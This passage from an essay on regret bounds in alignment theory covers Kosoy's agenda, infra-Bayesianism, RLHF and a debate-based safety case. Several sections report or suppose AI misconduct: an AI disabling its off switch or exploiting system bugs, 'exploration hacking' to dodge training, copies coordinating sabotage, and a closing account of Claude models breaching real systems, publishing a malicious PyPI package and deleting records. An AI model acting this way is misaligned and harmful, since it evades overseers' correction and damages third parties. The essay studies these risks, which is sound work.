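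Kosoy therefore wants a frequentist guarantee, meaning that the agent approaches optimal behaviour in every environment of some class. On this view, an agent has learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact, so the guarantee shows what an agent can learn and how much data it needs. That matters for alignment if the agent has to learn what people value. Kosoy also points out that evolution selected humans for gathering berries and running away from lions, yet humans can write code and design rockets. This hints that intelligence comes with some guarantee that holds well outside its original environment.

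In reinforcement learning, most frequentist guarantees are regret bounds. If the reward correctly represents what people want, a regret bound is to some extent an alignment guarantee too. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* derives a regret bound even for an agent that can't observe its reward directly and can only estimate it through experiments, which may reduce the reward it earns.

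With a finite list of hypotheses, being good on average and being good in the actual world are closer than they sound. The comparator is the best policy for the true environment, so expected regret is never negative. If the prior $\nu$ gives environment $M$ the probability $\nu(M)$, it follows that

$$R_T(M) \le \frac{\text{BayesRegret}_T}{\nu(M)}$$

Suppose there are 100 equally likely environments and some learner has regret of at most 1,000 in each. The Bayes-optimal agent has the lowest possible Bayesian regret, so that is also at most 1,000, and its regret in any one environment is at most 100,000, which is negligible over a billion rounds. A Bayes-optimal agent can therefore learn any finite class of environments that some other learner can.

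No agent can learn AIXI's class of environments, because it includes environments with traps, such as both versions of the two-button problem. Theorists who follow Kosoy's argument need to find a class that is rich enough to describe the real world but still allows a regret bound. Kosoy names two other obstacles that remain even when there are no traps.

### The password game

Suppose a learner enters a 20-bit password into a terminal, one bit per round. If the password is right, the terminal unlocks and gives a reward of 1 per round for as long as the learner stays. If it is wrong, the screen clears and the learner can start again. All other rounds give no reward.

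No mistake here is permanent, because someone who knows the password can unlock the terminal from any partial entry in at most 39 rounds, 19 to finish a wrong entry and 20 to type the right one. But a learner that doesn't know the password can only guess, and each failure rules out just one of 1,048,576 possibilities. It needs about 524,000 guesses on average, or about 10.5 million rounds.

| Length of the password | Diameter | Average number of rounds before the terminal unlocks |
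|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 19 | 5,125 |
| 20 bits | 39 | 10.5 million |
| 40 bits | 79 | 22 trillion |

Kosoy uses the game to rule out a regret bound for MDPs that grows only as powers of the description length, the diameter and the horizon, with the power of the horizon below 1. Such a bound would be useful because UCRL2's bound grows with the number of states, which is enormous in any realistic model, even one with a short description. A world of 100 objects that can each be in 10 conditions has $10^{100}$ states. Russo and Van Roy proved a similar result for bandits, where regret grows as the square root of the prior's entropy, a measure of how much there is to learn.

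No such bound can exist. Describing the password game takes a fixed number of bits for the rules plus the password itself. Going from 20 to 40 bits adds only 20 bits to the description and roughly doubles the diameter, but the wait becomes two million times longer. (UCRL2's bound survives because the game with a 20-bit password has about a million states.)

No learner, however intelligent, can guess a random password faster than by trial and error, but the comparator knows the password from the start. Kosoy therefore blames the way theorists define the guarantee rather than the agent.

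### When every hypothesis is false

The other obstacle is nonrealizability, which means the true environment isn't among the learner's hypotheses. A learner has to compute with its hypotheses, so they must be fairly simple. The world is far more complex than the learner, and it contains the computer the learner runs on.

Other agents make the problem worse, because if Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while Bob is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein avoided this with hypothetical devices called reflective oracles. Kosoy objects that all the agents must use the same oracle, as if somebody had designed them to be compatible.

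An example shows how Bayesian learning can fail here. Suppose every bit in a sequence is 0, and a learner has two hypotheses. The first is that odd-numbered bits are always 0 and even-numbered bits are 1 with probability 90%. The second is that all bits are fair coin tosses. For each pair of bits, the first hypothesis gives the observed outcome a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.25. After ten pairs, the evidence favours the second by a factor of more than 9,500. The learner now treats the odd bits as random, although the first hypothesis predicted every one of them correctly.

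Online learning theory handles this problem well for forecasting. The Weighted Majority bound holds even if none of the forecasters is right. Reinforcement learning is harder because another policy would have led to different states, and the learner can't see what would have happened there. Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) reviews the existing remedies. One adds a term to the regret bound that grows linearly with time, in proportion to the error of the best hypothesis. If that error adds 0.01 per round, the term is 10,000 over a million rounds. This remedy also usually requires a hypothesis that is nearly right in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to be accurate only within some region.

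A learner may not need the whole world to be realizable. Kosoy, in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, suggests that with enough computing power a human mind could be simple enough to be among the learner's hypotheses, while the world is still far too complex. An algorithm that works only in the realizable case could then learn to imitate a person, and so produce reasoning that copes with a world it could not model directly. Similarly, the theorems of Plaut and colleagues require the mentor's policy, but not the environment, to be in a known class.

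### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy and Alexander Appel's own remedy is infra-Bayesianism, in which a hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified. Kosoy's example is the hypothesis that all odd bits are 0, which makes no prediction about the even bits. Mathematically, this hypothesis is the set of all probability distributions under which the odd bits are 0. The set is convex because any mixture of two such distributions also makes the odd bits 0. The hypothesis would have been true in the earlier example of failure, whatever the even bits were.

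To choose an action, the agent assumes the worst about whatever a hypothesis leaves open. A hypothesis $M$ assigns each action $a$ a set $M(a)$ of distributions over outcomes, and the action's guaranteed reward is

$$f^M(a) = \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[r]$$

Suppose a robot can deliver parcels by a lift or through a crowded corridor. According to one hypothesis, the lift works 60% of the time, while the corridor works between 30% and 90% of the time, depending on what people do. The lift guarantees a reward of 0.6 and the corridor guarantees 0.3, so the best guarantee is 0.6.

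The comparator in Appel and Kosoy's definition of regret earns this best guarantee in every round. If $\theta \models M$ means that the environment $\theta$ always picks its distributions from the sets that $M$ allows, the regret of a learner $\pi$ is

$$\text{Regret}(\pi, M, T) = \max_{\theta \models M} \left( T \max_a f^M(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right] \right)$$

The environment may change over time and react to everything the learner has done. The learner has a useful guarantee if its regret grows sublinearly with time for every hypothesis on its list.

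If the people in the corridor are always helpful, a robot that always takes the lift earns 600 over 1,000 rounds and has no regret against this hypothesis, although the corridor would have earned 900. But if the list also includes the hypothesis that the corridor works at least 80% of the time, which is also true, a robot with low regret must earn nearly 800. Appel and Kosoy point out that such a learner always does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. This makes it less pessimistic than an agent that follows the maximin rule. It still has to learn which hypotheses are true, and it assumes the worst only about what they leave open.

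Infra-Bayesianism weakens realizability but doesn't remove it, because its guarantee is useful only if the learner's list of hypotheses includes one that is both true and informative. The hypothesis that anything can happen is always true, but it guarantees almost nothing.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a strategy's regret depends on the learner's hypotheses. If the learner treats each round separately and assumes nothing about the opponent, its best guarantee is 1 point per round, from defecting. Always defecting against tit-for-tat therefore has no regret, just as it has no external regret. Suppose instead that each decision is a plan for ten rounds, and the learner adds the hypothesis that the opponent may start with either move but then copies the learner's previous move. The best plan is to cooperate nine times and then defect, which guarantees 29 points. A learner with low regret must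 then average nearly 2.9 points per round, while always defecting earns about 1.

### What Appel and Kosoy proved

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm extends a method by Foster and colleagues from ordinary hypotheses to sets of distributions. In each round it does the following:

1. An estimator predicts what each action would lead to.
2. The learner chooses probabilities for its actions so that, as far as possible, any hypothesis promising much more reward than the learner expects also conflicts with the predictions. If such a hypothesis is true, the outcomes will then tend to expose the error in the predictions.
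3. The learner acts, updates the estimator, and drops every hypothesis that has conflicted with past predictions by more than a true one could.

The conflict between a prediction and a hypothesis is the squared Hellinger distance from the prediction to the hypothesis's set. Squared Hellinger distance measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1, so the conflict is 0 when the prediction lies inside the set.

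The estimator works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who bets against the market's predictions when they conflict with that hypothesis. The algorithm sets the predictions so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the predictions kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit steadily and eventually own more than the total, which is impossible. The predictions therefore can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis.

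But these predictions can still be too optimistic. Suppose a true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7 from some action, the action yields 0.8, and the market predicts 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the hypothesis but 0.1 too high. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor, who profits whenever rewards fall short of the predictions. With 1,000 hypotheses and a million rounds, their bounds limit the total conflict with a true hypothesis to about 21 and the total overestimate of reward to about 6,900. Each bound has about a one in a million chance of failing.

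How much regret this leaves depends on the decision-estimation coefficient, written $\text{dec}_\varepsilon$. This is roughly the most regret per round that a hypothesis can cause while its average conflict with the predictions stays below $\varepsilon^2$. If $\beta$ bounds the total conflict and $\alpha$ the total overestimate, each with probability at least $1-\delta$, then

$$\text{Regret} \le 2T\,\text{dec}_\varepsilon + \alpha + 2T\delta \qquad \text{with } \varepsilon = \sqrt{\beta/T}$$

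Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound, which is some distance below the upper bound. The table compares the two bounds but omits the difficulty of estimation.

| How $\text{dec}_\varepsilon$ shrinks | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret | The two bounds at $T = 10^6$, ignoring constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | None | 1,000 and none |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ | 31,600 and 1,000 |
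| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 100,000 and 31,600 |

Despite this gap, the bounds determine which classes a learner can learn at a reasonable rate. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some power of $\varepsilon$, and the estimator's errors are sublinear, regret grows as $T$ raised to some power below 1. No learner can achieve that if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of $\varepsilon$.

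The paper applies the theory to robust MDPs, where an adversary picks each transition from a permitted set. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret bound is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithms. The best earlier bound, by Tian and colleagues, grows as $T^{2/3}$ but depends less on the number of states. After adjusting for a difference in how the two papers scale rewards, and ignoring constants, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 100 million episodes with 10 states and 10 actions. In robust linear bandits, which Kosoy had studied in a master's thesis, the new bound is proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class rather than to the square of that dimension.

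The worst-case comparator makes these results possible. Tian and colleagues showed that in such environments, regret against the best policy in hindsight can grow exponentially with episode length. The learner in the robust MDP result starts again after every episode, so the theorem doesn't deal with traps. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and they leave open whether an efficient algorithm could have regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. An efficient algorithm with that rate exists for two-player games, but it must observe the opponent's moves. Here the "opponent" stands for whatever the learner can't model, which may not make observable moves.

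Kosoy has since extended the idea of partial hypotheses to prediction. In what Kosoy calls ambiguous online learning, the learner may give several labels at once, and its answer counts as correct if one of the labels is right and none is predictably wrong. Others have also taken up the approach. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that infra-Bayesian agents are more robust than conventional ones in the worst case.

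### Thinking instead of trying

In 2018, a commenter on Kosoy's first outline of the agenda argued that regret is the wrong standard for the largest decisions. The commenter wrote that asymptotic optimality makes sense for bounded problems but not for steering a civilization. People dealt with the gases that were destroying the ozone layer by thinking as well as by learning. They have so far avoided nuclear war the same way, since nobody can test theories of deterrence by starting wars.

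The commenter also worried specifically about learners with regret bounds that pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their beliefs, and act on it. Suppose such an AI gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would do good, perhaps because it would destroy other dangerous technology. The AI then has a 5% chance of starting a war each time it draws a hypothesis. If its beliefs don't change, it has a 64% chance of starting one within 20 draws.

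Kosoy replied that "learning" in this theory means only that the environment is unknown at first. An agent that already knows an action is bad need not try it. In the nuclear example, she expected the AI to discard the dangerous hypothesis before acting on it, but she had no proof. Her aim was to describe environments in which an agent can always learn enough about a trap before reaching it. The commenter did not object to that research, but doubted that our world is such an environment and did not want anyone to treat algorithms that depend on that assumption as safe.

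The commenter proposed an alternative closer to AIXI, in which designers choose a good prior and have the agent maximise expected utility, with no guarantee about other environments. Kosoy replied that exact Bayes-optimal planning is intractable even for a few small MDPs, whereas efficient approximations exist for some trap-free classes. Kosoy also argued that if an agent is only good on average over imaginary worlds, it is hard to explain why intelligence works so well in this one. The commenter answered that many priors arise through evolution and those that work survive, but granted that the existence of a simple prior that works in our universe still needs an explanation.

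The commenter seems right that existing regret bounds don't justify letting an AI make irreversible decisions for a civilization. Every bound so far assumes that there are no traps, that the agent can rely on someone who knows how to avoid them, or that danger increases gradually. A fixed prior doesn't solve this either, because the designers would have to get it right in advance, and Bayes-optimality alone gives them no way to check that they have.

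### Starting from the guarantee or from the algorithm

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws on neuroscience, wrote a longer critique, *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* (2021), which includes Kosoy's replies. Like most alignment researchers, Byrnes starts from an algorithm that might become very capable, such as a neural network or the human brain's learning algorithms, and asks how to make it safe. Kosoy starts from desiderata, precise conditions that would make any algorithm safe, and then looks for algorithms that provably meet them.

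One of Kosoy's desiderata is the Hippocratic principle, that an AI should not make things worse, judged by the user's own beliefs, than if the user had acted alone. Byrnes gives an example of how an algorithm might satisfy it. Suppose a user believes, accurately, that their own work over the next hour has at most a 1% chance of ending in disaster. The AI randomly samples five things the user might do in that hour from its model of the user, and does whichever looks best. Even if the AI always mistakes a disastrous option for the best one, the risk of disaster is at most about 5%. The AI takes over only when it can show that the expected benefit outweighs the added risk, and otherwise leaves the user to work.

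Byrnes's first doubt is that regret bounds seem to solve hard problems too easily, which feels to him as if the solution "got magically pulled out of a hat". For example, many researchers fear that a capable AI would stop people from switching it off. On Kosoy's approach, one would prove that the AI has low regret on a safe objective, without having to mention off switches. Disabling the off switch would score badly on that objective and so violate the bound.

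Kosoy again answers by analogy to cryptography, where a proof of security covers every possible attack within its assumptions and nobody has to list the attacks. She adds that reaching such a proof takes a lot of hard work, and that she uses the strange failures that worry Byrnes to check whether a model has assumed a problem away. This answers the charge that such an argument must be a trick, but the guarantee then depends entirely on the assumptions. For instance, the bounds cover only what an AI does through its intended outputs, so they would not apply to an AI that exploited a bug in its operating system. Kosoy has suggested running the AI on encrypted data to prevent this, but Byrnes notes that the known methods are extremely slow.

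Byrnes's deeper objection concerns how an AI would come up with good hypotheses. Byrnes doubts that an AI could ever invent new concepts as well as people do just by updating the probabilities of a fixed list of hypotheses, although that process looks harmless. An AI with that ability would have to choose what to think about, set itself subgoals, and learn which lines of thought are worth pursuing. It might then realise that it could think for longer if nobody could switch it off. Researchers would therefore have to solve the alignment problem inside the learning process before they could prove any regret bound, and the proof would have to discuss those "weird failure modes" at length.

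Kosoy agrees that advanced AI will need to direct its own thinking, but denies that this invalidates the approach. She says she is studying a class of desirable properties and makes no strong claims about how the algorithms work internally. In her view, any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have average regret, over some natural prior, that approaches zero as its horizon grows. She believes deep reinforcement learning already meets this standard, although nobody can yet describe the right prior or say how fast the regret falls.

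The two positions are partly compatible. A strong enough regret bound for a system that plans its own thinking would rule out harmful plans that lower the score, however they arose. Byrnes claims that nobody will find the proof without first understanding those plans. Kosoy's 2023 agenda includes a research direction on such systems, which she calls metacognitive agents. They can run programs and learn from the results, much as other agents learn from the outside world. Kosoy suggests starting points for that theory, such as algorithms that learn simple automata by asking questions, but the agenda does not yet include a regret bound for an agent that improves its own learning.

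## Alignment as learning from human judgement

For most tasks, nobody can write down a reward that represents what people want. The learner has to infer it from human feedback, such as comparing two results, objecting to a bad one or demonstrating a good one. Theorists have formulated learning from each kind of feedback as a problem about regret or a similar measure.

### Learning from comparisons

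*The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem* (Yue, Broder and colleagues, 2009) introduced a bandit problem in which the learner picks two options per round and sees only which one did better, never a reward. The journal version gives the taste of food and the perceived quality of search results as examples of rewards that have no natural scale but are easy to compare.

If option $i$ beats option $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$, let $\Delta_{ij} = q_{ij} - \tfrac12$. Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul (2018), in *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, give the usual regret for a round in which the learner compares $i$ and $j$, where $i^*$ is the best option:

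$$\frac{\Delta_{i^*i} + \Delta_{i^*j}}{2}$$

If recipe A beats B 60% of the time and C 70% of the time, serving B and C adds 0.15 to regret, and serving A and B adds 0.05. The only choice that adds nothing is serving A twice, but the learner gets no information from that comparison.

Many algorithms therefore compare options until they have found the best one with probability at least $1 - 1/T$, then play it against itself for the rest of the $T$ rounds. A wrong choice adds at most $T$ to regret and happens with probability at most $1/T$, so it adds at most 1 on average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that the lowest possible regret with $K$ options is of order $(K/\Delta)\ln T$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest gap between any two options.

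That result requires a consistent ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C by at least as wide a margin as in either of those comparisons. A group of people can easily violate this. If three judges rank three recipes as ABC, BCA and CAB, and a random judge decides each comparison, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. No recipe is a sensible comparator, since each usually loses to another. Measured against A, a learner that always serves C has a regret of −1/6 per round.

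The Bradley–Terry model rules out such cycles by assuming that every option $a$ has a numerical reward $R(a)$, and that

$$\Pr[a \text{ beats } b] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(a) - R(b))}}$$

An option wins 73% of comparisons when its reward is higher by 1, and 88% when its reward is higher by 2. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) calls this model a standard choice. It also assumes realizability, which means that the true reward function is among those the learner considers.

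### Counting surprises

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. One task is never enough to identify that function, because infinitely many reward functions would explain the same behaviour. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) therefore studies a sequence of tasks. The reward in task $t$ is $\theta^* + R_t$, where $\theta^*$ represents the person's general values and $R_t$ is specific to the task. The learner knows $R_t$ but not $\theta^*$. For a self-driving car, $R_t$ might reward parallel parking, while $\theta^*$ covers things like not boxing in the neighbours' cars.

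The learner proposes a policy for each task. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon$, the person is surprised and demonstrates what they would have done. The learner tries to keep the number of surprises low:

1. It maintains an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains every value of $\theta^*$ it still considers possible.
2. It acts as if the centre of the ellipsoid were the truth.
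3. After a surprise, it cuts the ellipsoid through the centre and discards the half that contradicts the demonstration. It then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

With $d$ unknown numbers in $\theta^*$, each surprise shrinks the volume by a factor of at least $e^{1/(2(d+1))}$. The learner never discards values very close to the truth, so the volume can't shrink forever, and the number of surprises is at most

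$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt{d}}{\varepsilon}$$

With $d = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is about 1,065, regardless of how many tasks there are or who chooses them. Amin and colleagues also prove that at least order $d\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ surprises are unavoidable in the worst case. A learner that can choose its own tasks needs far fewer demonstrations. It can offer different rewards for leaving a state, see whether the person leaves, and find the value of every state at once by binary search. Seven demonstrations are enough to find values between −1 and 1 to within 0.01.

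A bound on the number of surprises implies a bound on regret. If the loss on each task is at most 1, total regret over $T$ tasks is at most the number of surprises plus $\varepsilon T$. Setting $\varepsilon = 1/T$ makes the second term 1, so regret grows only logarithmically in $T$. But over 10,000 tasks, the person would have to notice a shortfall of one ten-thousandth.

Amin and colleagues defend their reliance on the person by saying that a suboptimal policy arguably shouldn't count as a mistake if the person doesn't realise it is suboptimal. That standard is reasonable for a coffee-making robot but poor for a system whose work is too complicated for people to check, because the worst errors may be the ones they fail to notice.

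### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers use comparisons to train language models, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose between responses, the developer fits a reward model to their choices, and training then shifts the language model towards responses with higher estimated rewards. A penalty keeps it close to the original model $\pi_0$. For a given prompt, the result is a policy that gives response $a$ a probability of

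$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\, e^{\eta R(a)}$$

where a larger $\eta$ means a weaker penalty.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) reviews earlier regret bounds for this process. Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that regret grows only as $\ln T$ even if the learner is greedy, meaning it always acts as if its current reward estimates were correct. Greedy learners often explore too little in ordinary bandit problems. But here, if estimated rewards lie between $-B$ and $B$, no response's probability falls below $e^{-2\eta B}$ times its original value, so the learner never stops exploring.

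Wu and colleagues measure regret against the best policy under the same penalty, which deliberately keeps giving some inferior responses. Kang proposes temperature-zero regret, which considers only the response that the reward model ranks highest. If $a^*(x)$ is the best response to prompt $x$ and $\hat a(x)$ is the top-ranked one, this is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[R^*(x, a^*(x)) - R^*(x, \hat a(x))\big]$$

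where $R^*$ is the true reward. Take two responses with true rewards of 1 and 0, which the model estimates as 0.5 and 0. The ranking is right, so temperature-zero regret is zero. But with $\eta = 1$ and equal starting probabilities, the policy gives the better response 62% of the time instead of the optimal 73%, and the older measure records a regret of about 0.028.

Kang proves that total temperature-zero regret stays below a constant however long the run. The proof assumes that the best response to every prompt beats all others by some fixed margin. Any reward function that picks a wrong response must then predict people's choices noticeably worse than the true reward function does. The probability that such a function fits the data best falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so these probabilities have a finite sum. With a fixed set of comparisons sampled from the original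 model, the number needed to reach a regret of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

In simulations with six possible responses, cumulative regret levelled off after about 100 rounds. The proven constant is far less encouraging because for pairwise comparisons it includes a factor of $e^{8\eta B}$. With $B = 1$, this factor is about 3,000 at $\eta = 1$ and 26 billion at $\eta = 3$. The margin assumption is also hard to accept for language, because changing a comma usually doesn't make an answer better or worse.

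Temperature-zero regret also leaves out the responses people saw while the learner was collecting feedback. Kang notes that it resembles simple regret, the measure for a learner with a trial period. It therefore gives a guarantee about the reward model but not about the learner's behavior during training.

### Errors that more data cannot fix

These RLHF bounds assume that people's choices come from a fixed reward function plus random noise of a known form. Collecting more comparisons averages out random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose a hesitant correct answer has a true reward of 1 and a confident wrong answer has a true reward of 0, but people choose as if confidence added 2 to the reward. They then prefer the wrong answer 73% of the time, and more comparisons make the learner more certain that it is better. A learner with zero regret under the reward function these choices imply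 always gives the wrong answer, so its true regret grows by 1 per round.

People's preferences can also change. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) drops the assumption that they are stable by letting an adversary set new preference probabilities in every round. It compares the learner with the best fixed option in hindsight, but if tastes have changed a lot, there may have been no good fixed option. This comparison also ignores any influence the learner has on people's preferences. Accounting for that influence would require policy regret.

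Even when feedback is accurate, a reward model that is wrong in rare cases can cause problems. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, by Fluri and colleagues, shows that a reward model with low training error can still produce a policy with high regret. For example, suppose the original model gives good responses (true reward 0.9) 9.9% of the time, mediocre ones (0.5) 90% of the time, and worthless ones (0) 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores the first two kinds correctly but gives the worthless responses a 1. Its average error on the original model's responses is only 0.001.

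| Strength of optimisation, $\eta$ | Share of worthless responses | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 2.3% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 60% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 0.004 |

Moderate optimisation helps, but strong optimisation concentrates on the error. In one-step problems like this, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. If every response has a probability of at least $p$ in the training data and the average error is $e$, the regret of the top-ranked response is at most $e/p$. With $p = 0.001$, an average error of 0.0001 limits regret to 0.1. For a language model, the probability of any particular long response is so small that this guarantee is useless.

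### Training where regret is highest

A learner can also learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct, as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin did. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies it with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese".

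Standard training maximises average reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is outside the corner in only 1% of mazes, a mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. The paper's first theorem generalises this. If the share of mazes that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the shortfall in average reward allowed in training, some policy passes training and still pursues the wrong goal afterwards.

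The alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret over all mazes, as in Savage's rule. Because the mouse can see the maze, a perfect policy has zero regret in every maze, so the lowest possible maximum is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every maze, and so in any later mix of mazes. Maximin, which maximises the lowest expected reward, would not do as well, because the worst case might be a maze where the cheese is out of reach, and the mouse would learn nothing from training there. Regret compares the mouse's reward with the best achievable in the same maze, which removes such mazes from consideration.

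In practice, the researchers used an adversary that looks for high-regret mazes and trains the agent on them more often. They compared this with standard training in three environments, varying the share of distinguishing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, and tested the agents on distinguishing mazes:

- With cheese in the corner, standard training needed a share of about 10% before the agent reliably learned the right goal. All the regret-based methods succeeded at 1%, and some at lower shares.
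- When a dish usually marked the cheese's position, standard training succeeded from about 1%.
- In a harder game with keys and chests, standard training again needed about 10%. One regret-based method did worse than standard training there because its estimates of regret were poor.

Calculating regret requires knowing the best achievable reward, which the practical estimator approximated with the highest reward the agent had ever earned in that maze. In the game with keys and chests, the agent seldom earned a high reward by luck, so the estimator could miss large regrets. When the researchers supplied the true maximum, their most flexible adversary succeeded in all three environments at every positive share they tested.

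The method also requires a reliable reward in rare situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in those situations. An adversary that searches for large regret according to a faulty reward model could then concentrate training on the cases where the feedback is least accurate.

### The low-stakes argument

*Low stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) sets rare failures aside by assuming that any small group of decisions has little effect. If the world changes, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on fresh data corrects it before the damage adds up. The main remaining task is to supply good feedback. Christiano splits alignment into this low-stakes problem and the problem of handling catastrophes, which an earlier post, *Learning with catastrophes* (2016), covers.

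Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected total utility if the system outputs $y$ at step $t$ and then acts as an aligned system would. If $y_t$ is its actual output and $y_t^*$ the aligned one, the total loss compared with an aligned system is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\big]$$

$U_t(y_t)$ is defined assuming aligned behaviour from the next step on, so it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$, and the intermediate values in the sum cancel. Let $\rho$ be the largest possible loss from one decision, and $k$ the number of steps before the system can learn from that decision. The goal is to keep the total loss to order $\rho k\sqrt{T}$.

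If a decision can lose at most $100, retraining takes 10 steps and there are a million decisions, the bound is $1 million, or $1 per decision, ignoring constants. Each loss includes all later consequences, so an irreversible mistake counts in full when the system makes it. In the two-button problem, pressing the wrong button once could lose $T$, so $\rho = T$ and the bound guarantees nothing.

Christiano admits that the supporting theorem is incomplete, because the regret bound for gradient descent needs convex losses, which neural networks don't have. He argues, plausibly but without proof, that if training can't find the best model, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike, and that the relevant comparator is the best model that training can find. The comparator may also change as the system becomes more capable. He expects similar methods to handle this, which is also plausible but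 unproven.

A more serious difficulty is a system that behaves well until it makes one decisive error. Before the error, retraining has nothing to correct, and afterwards it may be too late. The regret bound does not rule this out, because in the example it allows a loss equal to $k\sqrt{T} = 10{,}000$ errors of the largest possible size. Only the assumption that $\rho k$ is small rules it out. This is why researchers try to prove subconstant regret in theorems about mentors and catastrophic errors.

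Alignment failures can still cause harm when the stakes are low. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards allow big changes only in thousands of small steps. Things can still get much worse if people can't understand what each step does. A commenter on the post later argued that existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem. For that to be true, people, or the systems that assist them, must be able to judge work they could not have done themselves.

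### Debate as a source of feedback

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has developed the low-stakes argument furthest. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system in the sketch does AI research in an offline data centre. It works for about 12 hours and sends out something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the data centre.

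The feedback comes from debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a simulation of human judgement decides the winner. If honest answers are the best strategy, training should make the systems honest. The sketch has four main claims:

1. Training has made the systems play the debate game nearly as well as possible.
2. Systems that play this well give wrong answers in at most a fraction $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
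3. Continued training keeps the error rate low during deployment.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Because the feedback is imperfect, the regret bound has an extra term:

$$O\big(\rho k\sqrt{T} + \rho\,\varepsilon' T\big)$$

With the earlier numbers and an error rate of 1%, both terms are $1 million after a million decisions. After 100 million decisions, the first is $10 million and the second is $100 million. Regret therefore grows linearly in the long run, at a rate that depends on how often debate rewards a wrong answer.

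For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible, then argue that sabotaging a research project takes more bad actions than the system can fit into one run. If a run has 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1%, it contains 10 errors on average, which is too few if sabotage takes 50. But some runs can contain more errors than the average. Over 1,000 runs, the same error rate allows 10,000 errors, enough to put 50 into each of 200 runs. The argument therefore requires isolated runs, so that the system can't concentrate its errors in a few of them. Buhl and colleagues mention that copies of one system might coordinate even without communicating.

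The first claim also has a gap. A bandit algorithm explores because its designer programmed it to, but a capable system might avoid some strategies so that training can't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues, who call this exploration hacking, want evidence that the system isn't passing up large rewards, but say nobody yet knows how to get that evidence robustly. The second claim requires that human judges have no large systematic biases, and that debaters can't win with false arguments whose flaws are too hard to find. The sketch's proposed final check is to debate each paper several times and use it only if it passes every time. If five independent debates each miss a flaw 10% of the time, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases, but a bias that all the judges share would affect every debate.

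Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques. They concede that the third and fourth claims fail when stakes are high, and that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't operate in low-stakes settings. They still see a use for early systems that do alignment research under tight restrictions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work of this kind for using safety cases to justify a finished system, whereas safety-critical industries use them to reduce hazards throughout a system's life.

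### Did the 2026 incidents meet the low-stakes condition?

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records.

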